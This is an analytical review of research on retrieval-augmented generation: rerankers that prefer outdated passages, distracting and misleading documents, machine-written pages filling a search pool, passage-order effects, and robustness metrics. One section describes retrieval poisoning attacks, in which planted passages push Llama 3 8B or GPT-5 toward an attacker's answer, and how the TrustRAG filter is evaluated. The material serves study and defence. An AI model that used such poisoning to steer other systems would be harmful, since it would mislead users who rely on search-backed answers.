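An outdated passage often matches the question better than its replacement. In *FRESCO*, An, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 19 rerankers on such passages. They found facts that had changed since 2020, such as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, in Wikidata, a database that records when facts start and stop being true. They took passages from older and newer versions of the matching Wikipedia pages. Each question came with one current passage that answered it and 50 others that were either outdated or current but lacked the answer. Every passage carried its date.

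The study's main measure is mean average precision (MAP). Each question has only one correct passage, so MAP is the average of 1 divided by that passage's rank. The rerankers scored between 24 and 66 out of 100 on questions that explicitly asked for the latest fact. GPT-4o ranked the current passage in the top five for 98.9% of these questions but scored only 49.5, about what it would score if it always ranked that passage second. A generator given GPT-4o's top five passages would nearly always receive the current one, but often with an outdated one above it.

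Of the wrong passages that the rerankers placed above the correct one, 84% to 98% were outdated. An and colleagues conclude that rerankers prefer detailed but obsolete text. The percentages alone are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they depend on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated. If 90% were, about 90% of the wrong passages placed above the correct one would be outdated even with random ranking.

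The wording of the question also affected the scores. Qwen3-Reranker-8B had the best score, 66.3, on questions that explicitly asked for the latest information, such as "Who is the most recent person to lead Tottenham Hotspur as its head coach?" Its score fell to 58.5 on questions that only implied the present, such as who "is handling the head coaching duties". Several other rerankers scored slightly higher on the implicit wording than on the explicit wording.

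An and colleagues also had a language model repeatedly rewrite the reranker's instruction in response to its mistakes. On questions about facts that change over time, the best instruction raised the score of Qwen3-Reranker-8B from 62.4 to 79.2. On ordinary questions, whose passages had random dates, it lowered the score only from 60.9 to 59.4. A method that added a fixed bonus for newer text scored 77.8 on changing facts but only 40.3 on ordinary questions, so such a bonus can do a lot of harm when the date is irrelevant.

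### Why choosing the newest passage is not enough

FRESCO measures rankings, so it doesn't show what a generator does when it receives old and new passages together. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines answers to 144 difficult questions about changing facts. GPT-5.4 did best with web search, answering 70.1% correctly. To find out why models failed, the researchers reran each failed question with only the documents that contained the evidence, then added back the other search results. If the model succeeded with the evidence alone but failed with the other results added, they attributed the error to distraction. Distraction was the main cause of failure for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models in the test.

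Hu and colleagues argue that earlier tests with fixed documents made this problem look easier than it is. In the two most similar benchmarks, nearly all the distractors are older than the document with the answer, so a model can succeed by choosing the newest document without comparing their contents.

Their own benchmark, TREKBENCH-CTRL, adds other kinds of distractor. One question is about the record for Album of the Year wins. An outdated page reports a tie between Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, while a page from 2026 correctly reports that Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists, which is a different record. A model that relies on the newest page would answer Swift. The benchmark also includes old pages with new dates and pages with invented facts. The table shows percentage accuracy on prompts that all contain the evidence.

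| Other documents in the prompt | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen 3.8 27B | GLM 4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| Outdated | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Outdated, or about a slightly different question | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| The same mix plus redated and invented pages | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| The same documents with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell by about 6 points with outdated documents alone, and by about 15, 28 and 37 points in the later rows. The number and length of the distractors stayed roughly the same, so the difference comes from their content. The 6-point loss is only nine of 144 answers, but the losses from false pages are far too large to be chance.

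The models relied heavily on dates and web addresses. When Hu and colleagues swapped the web addresses of true and false documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. Swapping the dates of current and outdated documents lowered it by 7.3 points. This reliance may be reasonable, since a careful person would also trust a known newspaper over a suspicious site. If an invented page differs from a true one only in a name, the text may offer no clue to which is true, as with the repeated secret codes in the experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues. Two annotators could still identify the correct answer for all 30 questions they checked, so most questions probably remained answerable.

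Reranking by a combined score for relevance and date did not help GPT-5.4 mini against the false pages. With web addresses visible, accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 43.1% when the model received all the documents. Accuracy rose to 57.6% when a reasoning model first judged each document's relevance and reliability. But with GLM 4.7 Flash, the same kind of filtering lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%, so the effect of filtering depends on how well the model judges the documents.

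### Misleading posts about political claims

Many misleading texts contain no plainly false statement. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, built a fact-checking dataset, RAGuard, from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions. They had GPT-4 judge the claim with only one document as context, and labeled that document misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict.

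All eight models in the test were more accurate without documents than with retrieved ones. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of them and the average for all eight.

| Generator | No documents | One retrieved | Five retrieved | Misleading documents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
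| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |
| Average of all eight | 65.0 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 36.5 |

Zeng and colleagues report that increasing the results from one document to five raised the share of claims with at least one misleading document from 21.3% to 44.8%. Yet average accuracy fell by only about one point, and four of the eight models improved. The extra documents presumably also included helpful ones.

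Only 29.8% of the claims have any document labelled as misleading for them, so the 44.8% must either cover just those claims or include documents that GPT-4 found misleading for a different claim. If it covers just those claims, a search for five documents returned a misleading one for about 13% of all claims, which would help explain the small drop in accuracy.

The last column looks striking because guessing would give about 50%. This is partly due to how the researchers chose the documents. They did not remove claims that GPT-4 would have misjudged anyway, so some of the claims may be hard. But the effect is not peculiar to GPT-4. Other models also did badly, and GPT-4o, the model most closely related to the one used for labelling, lost less accuracy than any other model except the small OLMo-1B.

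In one published example, the document misled the model because it referred to the start of the COVID pandemic, while the claim referred to 2010. This resembles the true but misleading passages of Wang and colleagues. When four people judged 64 of the claims, the documents helped the two who knew little about politics but made little difference to the two experts.

### When generated text fills the collection

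A search system can also come to depend on machine-written pages without any visible change in its answers. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, simulated this with 1,000 search queries. They started with ten web pages per query and gradually added 20 pages written by GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model. They measured the synthetic share at three points:

- Pool contamination is the share of all available documents that are synthetic.
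- Exposure contamination is the synthetic share of the top ten results.
- Citation contamination is the synthetic share of the documents that the generator cites.

In one scenario, the model combined the original web pages into articles optimised for search engines. In the other, it wrote deliberately misleading articles without using those pages. The table compares BM25 with a ranker that used GPT-5-nano, at the start and once synthetic pages made up two-thirds of the pool.

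| Synthetic pages in the pool | Ranker | Exposure | Citation | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0.682 |
| None | Language model | 0% | 0% | 0.684 |
| Search-optimised | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 0.677 |
| Search-optimised | Language model | 80% | 82% | 0.702 |
| Misleading | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 0.656 |
| Misleading | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 0.679 |

A ranker with no preference would have an exposure of 67%, so both rankers favoured the search-optimised pages. Accuracy hardly changed because these pages repeated information from the originals. A language-model judge found the correct answer in 67% of the search-optimised pages, compared with 52% of the originals. The generator may also have known some answers already.

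However, stable accuracy does not reveal a loss of independent evidence. Ten synthetic articles based on the same few web pages can look like ten sources in agreement, and an error in one page could spread to several articles. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can outweigh a more credible source, so a generator may readily adopt the error.

The language-model ranker kept almost all the misleading pages out of the top ten, but this doesn't show that it can detect falsehood. The misleading pages began as clickbait and did not draw on the original search results, so they may have been less relevant or visibly worse. BM25 also ranked them far lower than chance would. The generator cited almost none of the misleading pages that reached the top ten, and accuracy with BM25 fell by less than three points.

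### Deliberately planted passages

In a poisoning attack, someone adds passages to the collection that a system searches so that the system gives a particular wrong answer. The attacker needs no access to the generator. Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested such an attack in *Prevented is Not Protected* by giving Llama 3 8B the top five passages for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from Natural Questions. With one planted passage per question and no defence, the model endorsed the attacker's answer for 35% of the HotpotQA questions and 42% of those from Natural Questions.

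On HotpotQA, 60 of the 100 answers contained the attacker's answer as text, but some only mentioned or rejected it, so this simpler count overstates the attack's success. With five planted passages, enough to fill the prompt, 96 answers contained it.

The choice of measure also affects how well a defence seems to work. With one planted passage, a filtering method called TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 errors on HotpotQA and cause 20 new ones. When Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the prevented errors but only 6 of the new ones. In most of the other 18 cases, the model had named the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it.

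Stronger models can also be vulnerable when they know nothing about the subject. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles and gave models tools to search and read them. When one false article appeared at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The true articles were still available and the model could keep searching, but it made about as many tool calls per question with the false article (6.6) as without it (6.5), and it remained confident in its wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search system scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

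This drop is much larger than those in the other studies, and the design of the test helps explain it. GPT-5 had no parametric knowledge to check the false article against, because Shah and Ozgur had removed questions that it could answer without searching. No true article contained a complete answer, so the model had to combine several, while the false one made detailed claims about the exact subject in one place. Shah and Ozgur placed the false article only at the top of the results, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its rank from that of its content.

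## Whether the order of passages changes the answer

Researchers measure the effect of order alone by giving the generator the same passages in different orders. Shah and Ozgur's test could not isolate this effect. In the earlier example, this means moving the Irish Sea passage from first to third place.

### The "lost in the middle" effect

The best-known test of this kind is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). It used 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each placed after 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages in the prompt. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the passages an embedding retriever ranked highest among those without it. It varied where the passage with the answer appeared in the list.

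Accuracy was highest when the relevant passage came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference was more than 20 percentage points. The model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the relevant passage and 56.1% when given no passages. When the relevant passage was in the worst positions among 20 or 30 passages, the model did worse than it did with no passages.

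These models are now obsolete, but the finding led to the common advice to put the best passages where the generator uses them most. Jin and colleagues, for example, proposed placing the top-ranked passages at the two ends of the list.

### Why position matters to a language model

*The Cost of Context* (2026) attributes the U shape to two features of language models. One is causal attention, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Every later passage can draw on the first one, so the first passage can affect the answer through all of them as well as directly. The other is position encoding, which marks each token's place in the prompt. Common versions weaken attention between tokens that are farther apart, which favours the passages closest to a question at the end. Passages in the middle benefit least from these two effects.

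Liu and colleagues tested the role of causal attention with Flan-UL2, a model whose encoder lets each token draw on text both before and after it. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when prompts stayed within the 2,048-token limit used in its training. With longer prompts the U shape returned, so causal attention cannot be the only cause. Training may also contribute, as *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that the U shape comes largely from the kinds of retrieval that training requires.

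In another test, the question appeared both before and after the passages, so that the model read it before processing them. This gave nearly perfect results when the task was to look up a random code in a list, but it hardly changed the effect of passage order on real questions.

### Distractors benefit from good positions too

Liu and colleagues moved only the relevant passage, but in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) also moved distractors. They used questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, and classified irrelevant passages by how distracting they were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether passages were relevant and whether answers were correct.

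In a controlled test, each prompt contained five passages, one of them relevant, followed by the question. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B in per cent.

| Other passages | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak distractors only | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| One hard distractor in 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| One hard distractor in 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

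With only weak distractors, moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. A hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 7.5 points in third place and by 6.7 to 7.9 points in fifth, next to the question. When the prompt contained no relevant passage, the model was more likely to answer if the hard distractor was at either end of the list (36% to 44%) than if it was in the middle (28% to 34%).

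Passage position affected Qwen's answers more than those of the three Llama models tested, perhaps partly because the Llama models could answer more questions correctly without passages. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 92.2% of the TriviaQA questions without any.

### Reordering real search results

The researchers then gave the generators real search results, which might include several relevant passages or none. They compared five orders:

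- Ranked order puts the top passage first, furthest from the question.
- Reversed order puts the top passage last, next to the question.
- Shuffled order is random.
- The "best for evidence" order puts the top-ranked passages where the model had made most use of a relevant passage in the controlled test.
- The "least distracting" order puts them where a hard distractor had done the least harm.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with the top five passages from the BGE retriever after reranking.

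| Generator | Ranked | Reversed | Shuffled | Best for evidence | Least distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No order differed significantly from shuffling. The same was true with ten passages and with other retrievers, with one exception. When Qwen received ten passages from BGE without a reranker, it scored 71.0% with the "best for evidence" order and 68.9% with shuffling.

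Cuconasu and colleagues explain this by noting that relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank high. An order that moves the top passages to favoured positions therefore helps both, and the effects mostly cancel out. With BGE and a reranker, 65.5% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten, compared with 62.8% without the reranker and 50.5% for BM25 alone. With the reranker, the share was 44.6% on TriviaQA and 76% on each of the other two datasets.

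This evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that retrievers return passages that lower accuracy for more than 60% of questions. The distracting effect is measured for each passage on its own, so the model may still have answered many of these questions correctly when given the full prompt.

Factors other than cancellation could also explain the small differences. Most of the top-ranked passages were relevant, so moving one often left another in a good position. Order also matters less when the model can answer without the passages.

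### Ranked order may still be a poor choice

The significance tests compared ranked and reversed order only with shuffling, not with each other. For Qwen, reversing the top five passages raised accuracy by 2.8 points, or 42 of 1,500 questions. Across all the models, retrievers and list lengths in the study, reversed order was more accurate than ranked order in 12 of 14 comparisons and 0.13 points less accurate in each of the other two. These comparisons use the same questions, so they are not independent, but the pattern suggests that putting the best passage next to the question helps slightly.

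Qwen's non-significant difference between ranked and shuffled order is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. Ranked order gave 37 fewer correct answers than shuffled order. If the test pooled all 1,500 questions, a difference of that size would be non-significant only if more than about 350 answers had switched between right and wrong, which would itself be a large effect of order.

In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the question at the start of the prompt and found the opposite result for ranked order. They gave Llama 3 8B the top five passages in ranked or shuffled order. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 5.7 points for four versions of the model fine-tuned for RAG, and by 0.6 to 1.3 points for two that used methods to reduce position bias. *ReFilter* (2026) also reports that standard RAG loses accuracy when the passages are shuffled.

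The two results are consistent if passages nearer the question have more influence on the answer. Ranked order puts the best passage next to the question when the question comes first, but furthest from it when the question comes last. This would also explain why Wang and colleagues, who put the question first, found that a false passage did far more harm before the correct one than after it. But none of these studies changed only the question's position, so other differences between them could also contribute to the results.

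### Individual answers can change while the average does not

If a new order corrects 50 answers and spoils 50 others, accuracy stays the same even though 100 answers have changed. Zhang and colleagues kept the relevant passage in one place and rearranged the other four. The model gave wrong answers to 50.8% of 1,000 questions when the relevant passage came first and the others were rearranged, and to 84.4% when it came last. These rates are much higher than a user would normally encounter, because a question apparently counts as wrong if any one order produces a wrong answer. They may also include questions that the model gets wrong in every order.

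Newer models also change their answers when the order of passages changes. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (*Same Evidence, Different Answer*, 2026) gave 18 models the same material in six orders and counted how often a model gave more than one answer. They tested short passages and whole documents separately.

| Generator | Short passages | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 8% |
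| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 34% | 29% |
| Average of all 18 | 41% | 26% |

Some of these changes are not caused by order, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer to 20% of questions across six different passage orders, but also to 11% when it received the same order six times. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 21% and 15%. For both models, more than half of the apparent effect of order therefore occurred without any reordering. This check covered only the two Gemini models, so the share due to order is unknown for the others.

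Order can matter even when every passage in the prompt is relevant. *Rank4Gen* (2026) tested every order of the passages in such prompts and found substantial differences in the results.

### Longer prompts and newer models

Cuconasu and colleagues used at most ten short passages, so their result may not apply to long prompts. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), Veseli, Chibane and colleagues tested six open models with context windows (the most text a model can accept) ranging from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They placed the relevant text at the start, middle or end of prompts that filled 6% to 100% of the window.

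The middle was the weakest position mainly when the prompt filled no more than half the context window. When the prompt filled more of the window, accuracy for text at the start fell to or below that for text in the middle, while text near the end kept its advantage. This may explain why some studies of very long prompts did not find the U shape. *HELMET* (2024) found a similar advantage for text near the end in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

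Larger and newer models seem to depend less on position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 20 passages and 500 questions in each of four languages. The table shows the accuracy gap, in points, between each model's best and worst positions when it answered without extended reasoning.

| Generator | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
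|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The differences were even smaller when DeepSeek models reasoned before answering. A gap of 2.1 points is only about ten questions, and the best and worst of five scores would differ somewhat by chance alone.

However, this test was easier than the original because Li and colleagues chose the other passages at random, whereas the 2023 study used a retriever's top results. GPT-5.2's small gap therefore doesn't show how it would handle 19 closely related passages. Some of the improvement since GPT-3.5-Turbo may come from the easier distractors.

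Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested much longer prompts. They hid invented facts at ten depths in text from Balzac's novels and asked 30 questions about them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly all the facts at every depth, in prompts of up to a million tokens for Gemini and 128,000 for DeepSeek. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% when the facts were halfway through the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly more accurate when the facts were near the start or end than in the middle, where its accuracy on questions that required inference fell to nearly 50%.

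In another test, the researchers spread ten facts through a full prompt and told the models not to make anything up. When most of the facts were near the middle, GPT-5 mini found none of them. The test used only one prompt for each arrangement, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

These tests placed facts at different points in a novel, where little of the other text resembles an answer. There is less evidence about long prompts made up of real search results. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports that reranking improved answers most with large amounts of retrieved text, even when the total amount stayed fixed. But each score is based on only eight questions, and the reranker may have changed which passages the prompt contained as well as their order.

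The best position for the relevant passage can also depend on the type of input. In *Lost at the End* (2026), which tested questions about images, models did best when that passage came early.

### Making the order irrelevant

Some researchers change how the model processes passages so that every order gives the same answer. The simplest approach is to process each passage separately and give them all the same position numbers. Because each passage is then processed without information from the others, it is harder for the model to combine facts from several of them.

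Yoon, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *RoToR*, keep the links between passages. Their method first sorts the passages by their text, much like alphabetical order, so the ranker's order no longer matters. The three passages from the example would always become British Cycling, Irish Sea, North Channel. The model then processes each passage as if it were last, so that it can draw on all the others, and rotates the rest without changing their sequence:

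| Passage being processed | Order the model uses |
|---|---|
| British Cycling | Irish Sea, North Channel, British Cycling |
| Irish Sea | North Channel, British Cycling, Irish Sea |
| North Channel | British Cycling, Irish Sea, North Channel |

An earlier method, PINE, also treats each passage as the last one, but it sorts the others by attention and repeats this throughout the model. Yoon and colleagues found that their fixed order was faster and more accurate than PINE. Their method needs no extra training, but it requires changing the model's internal calculations, which a developer cannot do with a model available only through a company's API.

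RoToR's answers can be consistent and still be wrong. When it processes the question, the passages stay in their sorted order, so one of them is always closest to the question. This makes any remaining position bias consistent but doesn't necessarily remove it. RoToR also discards the ranker's order, which could have helped the generator.

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and moves the passages that receive the most attention to the end of the prompt. This takes several rounds of sorting. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) found that, with prompts of 28,000 tokens, a single round corrected for position bias did not match the accuracy of several rounds.

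### Order can also affect the reranker

Some rerankers are language models that score several candidates in one prompt, so the retriever's ordering of the candidates can change their scores. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) compared five trained rerankers whose nDCG differed by no more than 0.01. When the researchers shuffled the candidates and kept those above a score threshold, the sets kept from different orders overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the reranker.

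When a reranker scores several candidates together, changing their order can change which passages reach the generator, removing evidence or adding a distractor. Averaging the scores from several orders reduces the problem, but each extra order requires another run. Frohmann and colleagues trained a reranker to give each candidate similar scores in different orders. When they shuffled the candidates, the final answer changed in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 14.9% to 16.4% for three other training methods designed to reduce the effect of order. A cross-encoder that scores one passage at a time avoids this problem.

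## How robust recent models are, and why studies disagree

Two studies of how language models handle imperfect context seem to contradict each other. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, found "surprisingly high" robustness in all 11 models they tested. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, reported that distracting text lowered scores by up to 80%. Much of the difference comes from what each study compared, how hard its questions were and how it averaged the results.

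### Three measures of robustness

Cao and colleagues took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, whose answers draw on several sources. They searched 20 million Wikipedia passages with BM25 and the embedding retriever BGE, and gave each model the top 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 results in ranked, reversed or random order. They used the retrieved passages without adding distractors or applying a reranker.

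A language model judged each answer right (1) or wrong (0). If f(q, k, o) is the result for question q with k passages in order o, and f(q, 0) is the result with no passages, the three measures are:

- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0), so the passages did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.
- Size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer is at least as good as with every smaller number of passages.
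- Order robustness is 1 minus twice the standard deviation of f across the three orders, averaged over all questions and sizes.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with 5 passages, wrongly with 10, and correctly with every larger number. It passes four of the five size comparisons and scores 0.8. A model that is wrong at every size scores 1, because extra passages never make its answer worse.

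All 11 models scored above 80% on each measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Most models also became more accurate on average with more passages. Every model except GPT-4o and o3-mini did best when the passages were in reverse order, with the best passage next to the question. This fits the pattern in the previous section.

An order robustness of 0.8 means that reordering the passages changed whether the answer was right in about 21% of cases. If one of the three orders gives a different result from the other two, the standard deviation is 0.47 and the order score for that case is only 0.06.

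### Why a larger model can score lower

Only a question that the model answers correctly without passages can lower the no-degradation rate:

no-degradation rate = 1 − P(correct without passages) × P(wrong with passages, if correct without them)

| Invented model | Correct without passages | Share of those answers lost | No-degradation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 20% | 94% |
| Large | 60% | 15% | 91% |

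Cao and colleagues found that larger models were less robust in some families. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had a higher overall robustness score than the 70B version. They explain that the larger model is better at keeping the answers it knows, but scores lower because it has more of them to lose.

The formula also guarantees a high score to any model that can answer few of the questions without passages. A model that can answer only 15% of them cannot score below 85%, however easily the passages mislead it.

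Mistral Large had a rate above 80%, yet its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval than without. On about 14% of the questions, it did worse with passages than without them. The researchers estimate that keeping its performance without passages on all of those questions would have raised its accuracy by 12 points. The paper's advice that developers need not worry much about whether to use retrieval is therefore too general for models that can already answer many of the questions without it.

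### Where the 80% figure comes from

Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench from 11 datasets, only three of which test RAG:

| Type of task | Datasets |
|---|---|
| RAG | SealQA, MultihopRAG, MuSiQue |
| Reasoning | BBEH-Mini (logic), AIME 2025 (mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (science) |
| Alignment | Self-awareness, survival instinct, BBQ (social bias) |
| Tool use | TauBench retail and airline customer service |

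The seven models, all of which reason before answering, worked on 2,766 problems in four settings: no added text, random documents, unrelated chat histories, and hard negatives, which look relevant but do not help. The researchers did not measure the distracting effect of these texts, so a hard negative is not necessarily a hard distractor in the earlier sense.

The 80% drop belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, although the abstract speaks of "state-of-the-art models". With hard negatives, its average score fell from 32.4 to 6.3. This average is a harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals:

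H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

Low scores have large reciprocals, so a single very low score can dominate the average. The model's score on the retail test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, out of a total of 1.74 for all 11 scores. Other ways of averaging the published scores give much smaller drops.

| Average for the 8B model | No added text | Hard negatives | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
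| Harmonic mean of all 11 scores | 32.4 | 6.3 | 81% |
| Harmonic mean without the retail test | 41.5 | 20.3 | 51% |
| Ordinary mean of all 11 scores | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% |

A 45% drop is still severe. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested when no text was added, the harmonic mean fell by 38% and the ordinary mean by 29%.

### Large losses on some retrieval tests

The three RAG datasets give a better idea of what happens to answers. The table shows scores without added text and with hard negatives.

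| Generator | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.6 points on SealQA and 51 on MultihopRAG, while gpt-oss-120b lost about 23 points on SealQA and fewer than 5 on MultihopRAG. A model's robustness on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its robustness on another.

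Artificial distractors cannot explain Gemini's losses on the RAG tests. The paper's main text describes the hard negatives as synthetic, but according to the appendix, the RAG tests used those already included in the original datasets. For other tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro itself wrote the hard negatives, with instructions to make each problem harder without changing its answer, so synthetic text does affect the overall averages.

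Gemini's errors on MultihopRAG were also consistent. For datasets that normally report accuracy, Lee and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of several answers, usually eight, was right. If they scored MultihopRAG this way, Gemini failed about two-thirds of the questions on every attempt.

The scores for single datasets call for some caution, though. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 28.0 on MultihopRAG with hard negatives in the main results, but in the paper's training experiments, apparently the same model scores 61.0 before any training.

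### The same result can look like a gain or a loss

The two studies use different baselines. Cao and colleagues compare answers based on search results with answers based on no passages. Lee and colleagues compare a prompt that contains distractors with the same prompt without them.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly with no passages, 85% with only the evidence, and 70% with the evidence and some distractors. Adding the evidence and distractors raises accuracy by 30 points over using no passages, which helps a developer decide whether to use retrieval. Accuracy is still 15 points lower than with the evidence alone, which shows how much accuracy better filtering could add. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern in Li and Ouyang's HotpotQA experiment.

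Studies also test models on different kinds of questions. Many questions in Natural Questions are about well-known facts, so a model can often answer correctly even when the passages are poor. MultihopRAG and MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, and SealQA focuses on questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results.

The choice of distractors probably widens the gap further, because a retriever's top 100 results include many weak distractors, whereas hard negatives are selected to be confusing. However, the results of Cao and colleagues may overstate the robustness of a system with a reranker, since Amiraz and colleagues found that reranking made the irrelevant passages in the top five more distracting.

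### Stable accuracy can hide changed answers

Adding irrelevant text or reordering passages can change individual answers without changing average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and added text makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. The no-degradation rate, with the original prompts as the baseline, would be 90%. That sounds robust, but users who ask one of the ten questions harmed by the added text would get a wrong answer instead of a right one.

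Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes by putting 10,000 tokens of meaningless invented words before each question. They used up to 500 questions from each of four tests. For every question, they collected 20 answers without the added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different texts. The change in a question's share of correct answers is Δᵢ, and two measures summarise these changes:

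- Instability is the average size of the change, whether up or down: (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n.
- Worst-tail degradation is the average loss among the 10% of questions that the added text harmed most.

In the example with 100 questions, instability is 20% and worst-tail degradation is 100%, although average accuracy does not change. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the researchers estimated how large each measure would be by chance and subtracted that amount. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, for models that answered without reasoning.

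| Generator | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3% | 47.3% |

GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the models that did not reason. On all four tests, its average accuracy changed by less than one point and its instability stayed below 5%. Mistral Large 3 lost 3.6 points on average, but 47 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions.

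Meaningless text sometimes raised accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, but it also had the highest instability in the study (13.6%). A developer who saw only the average accuracy could mistake this for an improvement and miss the answers that got worse.

The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. By contrast, Amiraz and colleagues found that the same passages tended to distract every model. A passage that offers a plausible wrong answer can mislead many models for the same reason, while meaningless text seems to affect each model differently. A test on one model therefore cannot identify which of another model's answers will change.

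These tests involved no retrieval, so they don't measure how much instability search results cause. But random web pages and earlier questions and answers on other subjects changed GPT-5.4's answers too, and even ten tokens of invented words had a measurable effect.

### When more reasoning helps

Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distractors, answers with longer reasoning were more accurate on some datasets, including MuSiQue, and less accurate on others. With hard negatives, the longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they examined.

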